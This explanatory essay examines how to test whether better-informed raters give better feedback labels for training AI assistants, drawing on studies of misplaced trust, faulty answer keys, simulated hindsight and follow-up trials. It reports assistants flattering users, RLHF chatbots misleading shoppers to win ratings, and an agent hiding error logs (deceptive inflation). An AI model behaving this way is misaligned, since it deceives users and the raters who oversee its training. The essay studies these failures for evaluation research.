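Raters who consult an AI system have to decide how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this from experience. Undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. For each participant, it defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth,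 it always argued against the participant's original answer, so that the researchers could measure how much participants still relied on it.

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. By the fifth conversation, 95% of those with the always-right assistant adopted its answer, compared with 80% for the half-right one and 61% for the always-wrong one. In the second experiment, participants never learned the answers, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so people who had heard four false arguments were about as easy to persuade as people who had heard four true ones.

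Participants had felt especially unsure about these fifth questions, so they may have been easy to sway. The third experiment therefore used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. This time the researchers assigned feedback at random.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Gave up a correct answer, with feedback | Gave up a correct answer, without feedback |
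|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. With feedback, people became wary of the bad assistant, but two thirds of those with the good assistant gave up a correct answer they had been sure of when the assistant argued against it. Feedback had taught them how reliable the assistant had been, but this did not help them recognise a false argument from an assistant they trusted.

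If the AI system that informs the raters is right on every practice question, they may learn to defer to it and then accept its mistakes on real work. Testing only on questions the system gets right would not reveal this, so the developer should include enough questions it gets wrong, and report separately how often raters change a correct answer to a wrong one on those.

Conversation added to the danger: across the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 42% of participants in conversation, but 17% when it stated an answer with no argument. The participants were students who had five short conversations. Professional raters who use the same tool for months might learn more, but they would still need some way to find out when it had been wrong. Michael and colleagues' judges saw the correct answer after every session, which may have contributed to their 84%. Raters can't get that feedback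 on questions without an answer key.

### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes too, even in widely used tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

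In February 2026, OpenAI reported a different fault in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the fault affects at least 16% of it. When the tests reject a correct program, a skilled rater who approves it will seem to have made a false approval.

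The same audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. If one of those models advises the raters and has memorized the solutions, it can make informed labels look very accurate on the test and then give much worse advice on new problems.

Some answer keys consist of expert opinions. *VisionQ* (2026) tests how well models compare images produced by different computer-vision methods. Its key takes the winner from the paper that published the images, so the option marked correct is always that paper's own method or a variant of it. Its creators call the key expert judgement and don't claim it is ground truth. Researchers know their own methods well, but they also choose which comparisons to publish. A rater who had read the paper would match this key by repeating the researchers' claim, without looking at the images.

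Reviewing only the questions where informed raters disagree with the answer key can make the informed labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and informed raters disagree with it on 20 of those and share its mistake on the other 20. The uncorrected key marks 20 right labels as wrong and 20 wrong labels as right, so the errors cancel out and the measured accuracy is correct. If the developer corrects only the first 20, the measured accuracy becomes 2 percentage points too high. OpenAI's audit had a similar limit. It looked at problems that models often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept broken ones.

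A fairer review also samples cases where the raters agree with the answer key. Dropping every disputed question leaves out the ones informed raters are most likely to get wrong, though it is simpler.

### From questions with a key to questions without one

Developers mostly need labels for questions that have no answer key, such as whether to leave a job or how to word an apology. A gain measured on reading questions carries over to these questions only if raters make mistakes on both kinds for similar reasons and the same information helps them.

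The developer can test part of that assumption by taking several kinds of question with known answers, predicting the gain on one kind from the gains on the others, and checking the prediction against the answer key. Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks provide a rough version of this test. Someone who had seen only the tasks with a hidden article would have wrongly expected debate to help on mathematics too.

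The benefit of a debate may carry over better to closely related claims. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people read a debate on one claim and then judged a related one. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer. Judges got 58.4% of the related claims right, almost the same as the 57.6% for claims they had seen debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and accuracy on the related claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better than on the debated ones, so the experiment can't rule out a large loss.

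The choice of questions also makes the gains look larger than they would be elsewhere. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every unhurried reader got right. Such questions are useful for studying debate because they leave plenty of room to improve, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how much information would improve an ordinary set of labels. Khan and colleagues also required that unhurried readers had rated the answer unambiguous. Requests for personal advice often have no unambiguous answer, and unhurried readers may disagree about them.

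If a task has no answer key, a developer can plant errors in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points so they could count how many errors the experts noticed. They planted errors only where the experts' verdict was clear and where nobody needed outside knowledge to spot the mistake. A developer could do the same with advice by inserting a false claim into a good answer and checking whether informed raters mark it down.

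Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones a model makes on its own. Wen and colleagues tested an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF-trained model. If human raters show the same pattern, their success with planted errors will overstate how many of a model's own errors they catch.

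### From accuracy to users' interests

Even a perfect answer key shows only whether an answer is correct. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined whether a more accurate assistant also pleases people and helps them with their work. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy and independent judgement first while staying respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic.

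All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general knowledge test. Their scores differed much more when a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

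People liked the accuracy-first version less than the default. In the first user study, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the default. Participants also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default and found it less respectful than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default, which was already quite sycophantic and agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

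In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. A separate model then graded the emails from 0 to 5. Final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The accuracy-first version led the default by an estimated 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18. Emails improved by only 0.30 points on average from first draft to last, so an advantage of 0.18 would matter. The results don't rule out an advantage that large, or a small disadvantage.

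Suppose a developer finds that informed labels favour the accuracy-first version, that the TruthfulQA key agrees, and that users' own ratings favour the default. These results don't establish that the informed labels corrected a bias in the users' ratings. The users were rating conversations about policy questions with no agreed answer, so a lower rating didn't mean they had mistaken a false claim for a true one. They may have disliked hearing disagreement that was good for them, or found the assistant cold, which is a real drawback for the person using it. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both tone and agreement, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

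Participants' confidence in their opinions raises the same difficulty. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. Losing confidence helps someone who was too sure of a weak argument but harms someone whose reasons were sound, and the question of whether a four-day week should be standard has no answer key.

The study measured accuracy, approval and writing quality on three different tasks, so it doesn't show whether anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. Naveed and Fain suggest measuring accuracy, agreement and style within a single conversation. To check users' interests, researchers would also need that conversation to involve a goal the user has, so they can see whether the more accurate assistant helped the user achieve it.

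## Checking labels where users are assigned a goal

A researcher who assigns someone a goal can work out how good each of that person's decisions is. For example, if a participant is told to buy the cheapest 8K television from a set of three, one choice is best, and anyone with the specifications and prices can calculate how much worse the others are. Scoring what people do after a conversation can also reveal answers that are accurate, and so match an answer key, but are unhelpful.

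Economists have run experiments like this since the 1940s, when Edward Chamberlin gave his Harvard students cards that made each of them a buyer or a seller. A buyer's card stated what one unit of a good was worth to them. A buyer with a $10 card who paid $7 gained $3, whatever they thought of the good itself. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) set out the theory of induced value, on the premise that the behaviour of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help economists develop and test theories about the wider economy. The motivation is usually money. Without payment, the buyer is only pretending that the good is worth $10 to them. If the experimenter pays out the $3 gain, a buyer who wants more money has a reason to act as though the good were worth that much to them.

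### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues, whose paper on simulated hindsight appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, tested their method on shoppers with assigned goals. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from b

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from w

As before, s is the true state of the world, U(s) is its value to the shopper, and b is the shopper's belief after the chat. The new term, w, is a world model's estimate of s. A world model predicts consequences, and here it is a language model. The chatbot's words can change b but not w, as long as the world model isn't given the chat.

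In the earlier example, a television was worth 1 with 8K and −1 without it, and a false assurance raised the foresight value to 0.9. If the chance of 8K is 20% under the world model, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, with or without the assurance. The chatbot can still raise its score by steering the shopper towards a different television, but only if that television has a higher expected value under the world model.

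This removes the reward for making a purchase sound better than it is. But if the world model wrongly put the chance at 80%, the same television would get a hindsight value of 0.6, and training would teach the chatbot to recommend it. The argument also applies only to what the simulated outcome reveals. Liang and colleagues had evaluators judge the chat and the outcome together, so evaluators still had to rely on the chatbot's claims for anything the outcome didn't show, such as the prices of the other dishwashers in the failure described earlier.

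Liang and colleagues also work out how much of the future a rater needs to see. In their model, each step after the decision counts for γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1. If the rater sees N steps, the unseen steps can change the difference in value between two conversations by at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ), where R is the difference between the best and worst reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, which might suit a career decision better, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. The result assumes that raters see what would really happen, so it doesn't bound the harm from a bad simulation.

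### Scoring a purchase

The criterion in these experiments is the shopper's utility. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an item without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the shopper paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the shopper pays $1,000 for another 8K set, the utility is 800/1,000 = 0.8.

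These numbers reflect judgements about what matters to a shopper. Paying twice the necessary price lowers the score by 0.5, while buying an unsuitable item lowers it by 2, however little the item cost. A shopper who leaves without buying scores 0, whether the shop had nothing suitable or the chatbot hid a suitable item. Under this rule, a shopper who isn't sure whether the cheapest candidate has 8K should buy it if the chance is better than even. Someone who can return a television free of charge could sensibly buy at a lower chance, so even with an assigned goal, the score measures the interests of one kind of shopper.

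To train their chatbots, Liang and colleagues built imaginary shops with ten kinds of product. Each customer saw three options with a price and eight features, some of which the shop's records left unspecified. Only the chatbot could see these records. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the consequences and chose the better of two chats. It produced 11,000 comparisons for each task.

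In one set of runs, a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, learned from preferences given right after the chat. Its average utility was −0.71, but its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on partial hindsight, limited to the item the customer bought, gave a utility of 0.18 and a rating of 0.41. When the model simulated the consequences itself, its simulations were less accurate, but utility was still 0.12. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while utility fell for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

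### What people bought and how they rated it

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. They drew 10 shopping scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200 and assigned 20 people to each. Half of each group used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (RLHF), and half used the one trained on simulated hindsight (RLHS). Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, and then bought something or left without buying. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

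| Average result | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings would not have helped a developer choose between these chatbots, because they were almost equal and slightly favoured the worse one. The hindsight ratings favoured the better chatbot by more than a point. This supports the weak claim about informed labels, but only for two finished assistants and one kind of decision.

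It is less clear how well the labels track utility from one conversation to the next. Liang and colleagues found a significant correlation between immediate ratings and utility for the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47). They don't report correlation coefficients, but with 100 people per chatbot, those p-values correspond to coefficients of roughly 0.34 and 0.07 in size. Even for the RLHS chatbot, the more truthful of the two, immediate ratings would account for only about 12% of the variation in utility. A direct test of the informed labels would check whether hindsight ratings correlate with utility more strongly than immediate ratings do on the same chats. The study collected the data for this comparison, but it was not among the four hypotheses tested.

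### How far the design limits the result

People who bought nothing received no new information, so their second rating wasn't an informed label. If a chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K, a shopper satisfied with that answer would leave and still be satisfied at the second rating. The published figures limit how many participants could have bought nothing. A non-buyer's squared utility is 0 and a buyer's is at most 1, so the share of participants who bought something must be at least the average squared utility. The reported averages and standard deviations put that minimum at 78% for the RLHF chatbot and 54% for the RLHS chatbot. Up to 46% of the RLHS group may therefore have bought nothing, which could partly explain why its average rating barely changed between the two ratings.

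Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and the utility rule depends mostly on that same fact, so the new information was close to the criterion itself. Because the researchers had invented the products, the fact was certain to be right, and the ratings and the criterion couldn't share an error from a faulty specification sheet. But buyers could easily guess which way their second rating should go, and without an active control group the study can't rule out a demand effect.

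The chatbots' answers were also written in advance, so everyone who asked the same chatbot the same question in a given scenario read the same reply. A single false sentence could therefore mislead ten people. The reported p-value for utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, matches a calculation that treats all 200 participants as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Liang and colleagues report that the RLHS chatbot consistently did better across scenarios. If it did better in all ten, a test that counts each scenario once would give a p-value of about 0.002. That would still be strong evidence of a difference between these two chatbots, but ten scenarios are a small sample of the situations in which people would use a shopping assistant.

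Participants were paid a flat $1.10 to pursue someone else's goal. Smith's buyers had money at stake, but these participants lost nothing by choosing the wrong television and could return it at no cost. Some may have rated the chatbot's manners because they didn't care about the resolution. People who had spent their own money might have been angrier about a false claim, or more inclined to defend their purchase, so the size of the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is a poor predictor of what real customers would do.

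The training labels came from a language model, not from people. To check whether the model's labels could stand in for human ones, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 training scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as the model in all 10. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%, and a majority vote counts a 16–14 split as full agreement. The description of this check also mentions no outcomes, so it seems to have tested the model's immediate preferences, not its hindsight ones. The human study therefore shows that people did better with a chatbot trained on a model's hindsight labels, but it didn't test training on people's own hindsight ratings.

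Simulating the consequences was easy in these shops because the outcome depended on one feature in a product record, but there is no such record for someone who asks whether to leave their job. If a world model tends to predict that people who resign find something better, a chatbot can score well by advising everyone to resign, without lying. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for decisions that unfold over many stages. Their result with the weaker world model is encouraging only where a weaker model still gets most outcomes right.

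Using real purchases would avoid the simulation, and *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on them made a shopping agent better at recommending products. But shoppers buy a television before they use it, so a shopper who believed a false 8K claim would still count as a success, as they would with an immediate rating.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

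*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically describes a wider problem, of which the shopper's mistake is one example. G is the true value of what an assistant did, and G_obs is the value a rater expects after seeing only part of it. The difference between them is called the overestimation error when G_obs is higher and the underestimation error when G is higher. When a false assurance leads a rater to expect a value of 0.9 from a purchase worth −1, the overestimation error is 1.9.

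Ordinary RLHF trains the assistant to maximise G_obs, its value as it appears to raters, rather than its true value G. Suppose the best possible assistant has a true value of 5 but looks like a 4, and RLHF produces one with a true value of 3 that looks like a 6. Raters undervalue the best assistant by 1 and overvalue the trained one by 3. Since G_obs − G is the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, moving from −1 to 3 requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that whenever RLHF produces an assistant that looks better than the best possible one but is worse, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the assistant gains by making raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to make raters underestimate it less. They assume that what happened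 fully determines what raters see, with no random noise.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. A trusting rater rewards the assistant for hiding error messages. A suspicious rater assumes a silent log means the assistant skipped the job, and so rewards it for printing pages of unwanted detail. A developer who informs raters only by warning them that assistants lie may therefore end up rewarding unwanted detail instead of hidden errors.

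Lang and colleagues show that leaving raters uninformed and correcting for their beliefs during training can fail even when the developer knows those beliefs exactly. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. The developer can then learn only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. An average of 3 could mean that both are worth 3, or that the installation is worth −4 with error messages left on and 10 with them switched off. In small simulations with artificial raters, correcting for beliefs led to the best behaviour in three cases out of four, compared with none for ordinary RLHF, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

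Partial hindsight left the same kind of gap in the case of the $950 dishwasher. Liang and colleagues also tried oracle hindsight, which shows the evaluator all the outcome information, but a real customer rarely finds out how the rejected options would have worked.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) calculate how much damage raters' mistaken beliefs about the skill of the system in training can do. A rater who expects a self-driving car to steer perfectly may prefer a short route along a cliff, and a clumsier car that learns from that preference may drive over the edge. The paper defines ideal beliefs as those that would lead raters to give the labels that produce the best trained system. If a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained system's expected total reward falls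 by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5.

The formula supports the idea that better beliefs limit the harm from bad labels, but a developer can't use it to certify a set of labels. The proof assumes perfectly consistent raters and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation, which a language model doesn't do. Dandekar and colleagues also treat the ideal beliefs as a theoretical reference point and don't propose estimating them, so δ remains unknown. The ideal belief may also differ from the accurate one. In their simulation of a system that made random moves 10% of the time, labels based on the belief that it made none led to an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels based on the true rate.

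Dandekar and colleagues found in an experiment with people that such beliefs can change labels. One group of 46 watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and another 46 watched it crash. Both groups then compared pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, and chose between faster and more cautious driving. The group that saw the crash leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015), although neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Because a developer could shift the labels in either direction by picking the video, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's behaviour.

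### A test that needs no assigned goal

Assigning a goal makes the value of a decision known, but it replaces the participant's own preferences with the researcher's. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) kept those preferences by asking people to value the same payoff under two descriptions. One description is complex, such as $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily. The other gives the result, $10 × 1.02³⁶, or about $20 in 36 days. Participants don't learn that the two are equivalent.

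A patient person might value $20 in 36 days at $18 today, and an impatient person might value it at $10, but either should give the same figure for both descriptions if they understand compound interest. If their figures differ, they have misunderstood the complex description, and the difference is the most they can lose from that misunderstanding. For example, someone who values the investment at $16 when it is described simply and at $12 when the description is complex will turn down the complex version at a price of $13, and miss a gain of $3 by their own standards.

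Ambuehl and colleagues used this gap to evaluate a lesson on compound interest based on a popular investing book. Some participants also received practice questions with individual feedback. Both versions of the lesson worked about equally well by the usual measures. People scored higher on a test of financial knowledge and placed a higher value on investments with compound interest, which many people undervalue. But only the version with practice and feedback reduced the average severity of errors.

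Without practice, the lesson raised people's valuations whether they had been too low or too high. For example, suppose two people both value the simple version at $16, but one values the complex version at $12 and the other at $18. Their gaps are $4 and $2. A lesson that adds $4 to each complex valuation closes the first gap and widens the second to $6, so the average gap stays at $3. A researcher who looked only at the average valuation of the complex version would see it rise from $15 to $19 and might conclude that the lesson had corrected a bias.

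Two other versions of the lesson help explain this. One kept the rhetoric, including a line about the power of compound interest attributed to Albert Einstein, but dropped most of the substance. It changed valuations almost as much as the full lesson did but hardly affected test scores. The other kept the substance without the rhetoric, and it raised test scores but had little effect on valuations. Informed raters could go wrong in the same way. After reading about sycophancy, a rater might define it correctly but still mark down every friendly answer, including those that deserved high marks. Neither a quiz on the reading nor a fall in the average rating would reveal this problem.

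To apply the method to shopping chats, a developer could ask people the most they would pay for a television after talking to the chatbot, and separately for one described by a plain and complete list of what it does. Informed raters should favour the chats that leave a smaller gap between the two amounts. The stakes here would be small, but Ambuehl and colleagues cite evidence that people make similar reasoning errors even when a month's wages depend on the answer.

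The method requires someone who knows the consequences and can state them simply, which is possible for a television but not for a decision to leave a job. It also detects only misunderstandings of the complex description. Someone who is too impatient for their own good will undervalue both versions equally, so their gap will be zero. Ambuehl and colleagues see this as an advantage, because their measure of misunderstanding remains valid when people have other biases. For a developer who wants to make the strong claim, it is a limitation, because a gap of zero doesn't show that the person's choice was free of error.

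## Following up what happened to users

Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave their job already has their own goal, and no researcher can calculate the best choice for them. But a developer can follow up later and check the labels against what happened after the conversation, such as a new job, a repaid debt or a change in well-being. The developer has to decide which outcome to measure, how long to wait, whom to compare the users with, and how to connect each outcome to a label.

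### Which outcome, and when

*Position* (2026) recommends established questionnaires on general well-being, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside outcomes specific to the user's decision. Specific outcomes usually change sooner. Good advice about insomnia might improve someone's sleep within two weeks but hardly change their satisfaction with life. But a specific outcome can miss harms elsewhere, as when someone follows advice to work longer hours, gets promoted and sees less of their children.

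Two reasonable outcomes can also favour different assistants. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. In the first version of the paper, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer's preference between the two would therefore have depended on whether they had picked loneliness or dependence as the criterion.

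Those differences may not be real. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The first version had adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which depended partly on the condition. People averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the more engaging voice, so someone who used text for six minutes was a keener user than most of the text group, while six minutes was typical for the voice group. Adjusting for time compares these two people, which brings back differences that random assignment had removed. For the same reason, a developer testing labels shouldn't adjust for how long users chatted or whether they took the advice.

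Retention is the easiest outcome to collect because companies already record whether users come back. However, a user may return because the last answer helped or because they have come to depend on the assistant. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. They chose how much to use it, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness. Still, a developer who counted every return as a success would have counted these users among the best results.

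How long to wait before following up depends on the decision. A shopper knows within a day whether a television has 8K resolution, while someone who changes career may need a year to judge the move. BITE, a system described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), sends follow-up questions when a user's later actions trigger them, rather than on a fixed date. Some effects may also appear only with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days, and those with a personalised model came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information.

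### Randomising users between two sets of labels

People's lives change whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly during the four weeks of the MIT and OpenAI trial, but everyone in it used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. To test a label, the developer needs two groups of users who differ only in which label it used to choose their answers.

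Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to someone who is thinking of resigning. Naive raters prefer the reply that praises the user's courage, and informed raters prefer the one that asks about savings. The developer randomly chooses which reply the user sees, does the same for thousands of other users, and compares how the two groups are doing some months later. Because the choice is random, the groups should differ only by chance in their savings, health and temperament. If the group that received the informed raters' choices does better, the informed labels served those users better on that outcome. Random assignment also lets the developer link the difference in outcomes to the labels without working out which sentence of which reply helped.

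When both sets of raters prefer the same reply, the user gets that reply whichever group they are assigned to. Leaving those users out makes the trial much smaller. Suppose the raters disagree on 20% of requests, and on those requests the informed choice raises the share of users who reach their goal from about 50% to 55%. Across all requests, the gain is only 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in an outcome that about half of people reach, a trial needs roughly 4/d² people per group, which is 40,000 for a 1-point difference and 1,600 for a 5-point difference. The developer could therefore label 16,000 requests, randomise the 3,200 where the raters disagree, and follow up only those users.

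No published trial appears to have made this comparison with users pursuing their own goals. The closest is the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, but its labels came from a language model and its shoppers were given their goals.

A trial that follows up users may be hard to run partly because raters can't study a specification sheet while a user waits for a reply, and a true hindsight label doesn't exist until someone has acted on the advice. A developer would probably have to train one reward model on each set of labels and use the two models to choose replies. The trial would then test the reward models as well as the labels. If it found no difference, the labels might be equally good, or the models might have failed to learn how the labels differ. Conversations also diverge after the first reply that differs, so each user would have to stay with the same reward model from that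 point on.

The analysis should include everyone, even people who ignored the advice. This approach is called intention to treat, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) used it in a randomised trial of a well-being app for students. If 75% of users act on a reply, and acting on the informed choice helps them by 4 points, the average gain across all users is 3 points. Dropping the other 25% would raise the reported gain to 4 points, but it could also bias the comparison. If informed raters favour more demanding advice, only the most determined users who receive it will follow it, and they might have done well anyway.

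### The UK trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial in July 2025 that comes close to this design. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes the trial, which used a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their situation, and was then randomly assigned to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

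In eight versions, the model discussed the person's problem. These versions covered every combination of whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether the model could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. Everyone completed well-being questionnaires before and straight after the conversation, and 2,190 people (about 95%) returned to complete them again two to three weeks later.

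At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups reported that they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of people in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. The control group could also report following advice because the model made suggestions in those conversations too. Without this comparison, the 75.6% figure would look like a large effect.

| Result at follow-up | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
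|---|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice for making them feel better (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being had improved | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The last two rows compare people who followed the advice with people in the same group who didn't. Those who followed it reported more benefit, but people who followed suggestions about a hobby reported much the same benefits. The difference may therefore arise because people who follow advice are readier to change, or keener to report good news. Luettgau and colleagues give both explanations and add that acting on any suggestion may do people good.

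The comparison between randomised groups avoids this problem. The researchers combined the questionnaires into one well-being score, scaled so that one unit is roughly the standard deviation at the start. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If the trial had ended with the conversation, the advice would have looked slightly harmful. The later interval rules out all but a very small average advantage over the hobby chat.

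The trial had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so its results don't show that the conversations were useless. It also measured one short session, and two or three weeks is too soon to know whether a job application or a difficult talk with a partner was a good idea. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* found gains in positive emotions and in students' sense of belonging, but it tested an app built for well-being, and its outcomes were also self-reported.

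Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the UK team also counted how many got worse. On short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of people in each condition moved into the clinical range or deteriorated by a meaningful amount. The rates were much the same whether people had received advice or chatted about hobbies, but they might have caused alarm in a study without the hobby group. The results might also have been worse without the automated checker, which screened every message and replaced any it flagged. The researchers estimate that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen a potentially harmful reply.

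Part of the trial randomised people between two versions of the same adviser, one with access to personal details and one without. With access, 77.7% of people followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without. Their well-being at follow-up was also higher by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08), though still no higher than in the hobby group. The same design would test informed labels if it compared a version of the adviser trained on them with one that wasn't.

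Judging by the width of that interval, a trial of this size would detect a true difference of 0.05 about four times in five. Two sets of labels might produce a much smaller difference, since many of the labels would be the same. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about six times as many people, or roughly 12,000, even with well-being measured at the start. People's scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or higher, so subtracting the first score from the last removes most of the variation between people. If r is that correlation and the spread of scores stays the same, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single score. With r = 0.89 that is 0.22, so the trial needs about a fifth as many people as one that measures well-being only at the end.

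### Whether ratings predicted what people did

Right after the conversation, participants in the UK trial also rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and how likely they were to follow it. These ratings are naive labels, since participants gave them before trying the advice. Together, they were much better than automated measures of the conversation at predicting who would follow the advice.

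Most of that came from the rating of intention to follow the advice. Each extra point on that rating roughly doubled the odds of following the advice, which would raise a 76% chance to about 86%. Surprising advice was also somewhat more likely to be followed. The ratings of value, safety and concreteness added nothing detectable once the model included the other ratings. However, someone who finds advice valuable probably also intends to follow it, so the intention rating may already account for the effect of value.

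Whether people follow advice is a poor measure of whether they benefit from it. An overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. If flattery makes people more willing to act, a label that predicts their actions may partly measure how persuasive the assistant was. Luettgau and colleagues don't report whether the ratings predicted later well-being, which the developer would want to know. Even if they did, cheerful people could give higher ratings and also feel better three weeks later.

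### When users choose for themselves

Developers have far more records of ordinary use than of randomised trials, and could follow up ordinary users instead. Research on loneliness shows why the results are hard to interpret. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one of the four surveys, 979 completed all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

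People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for company and personal advice four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Since isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other, a simple comparison of users with non-users would mix the two effects.

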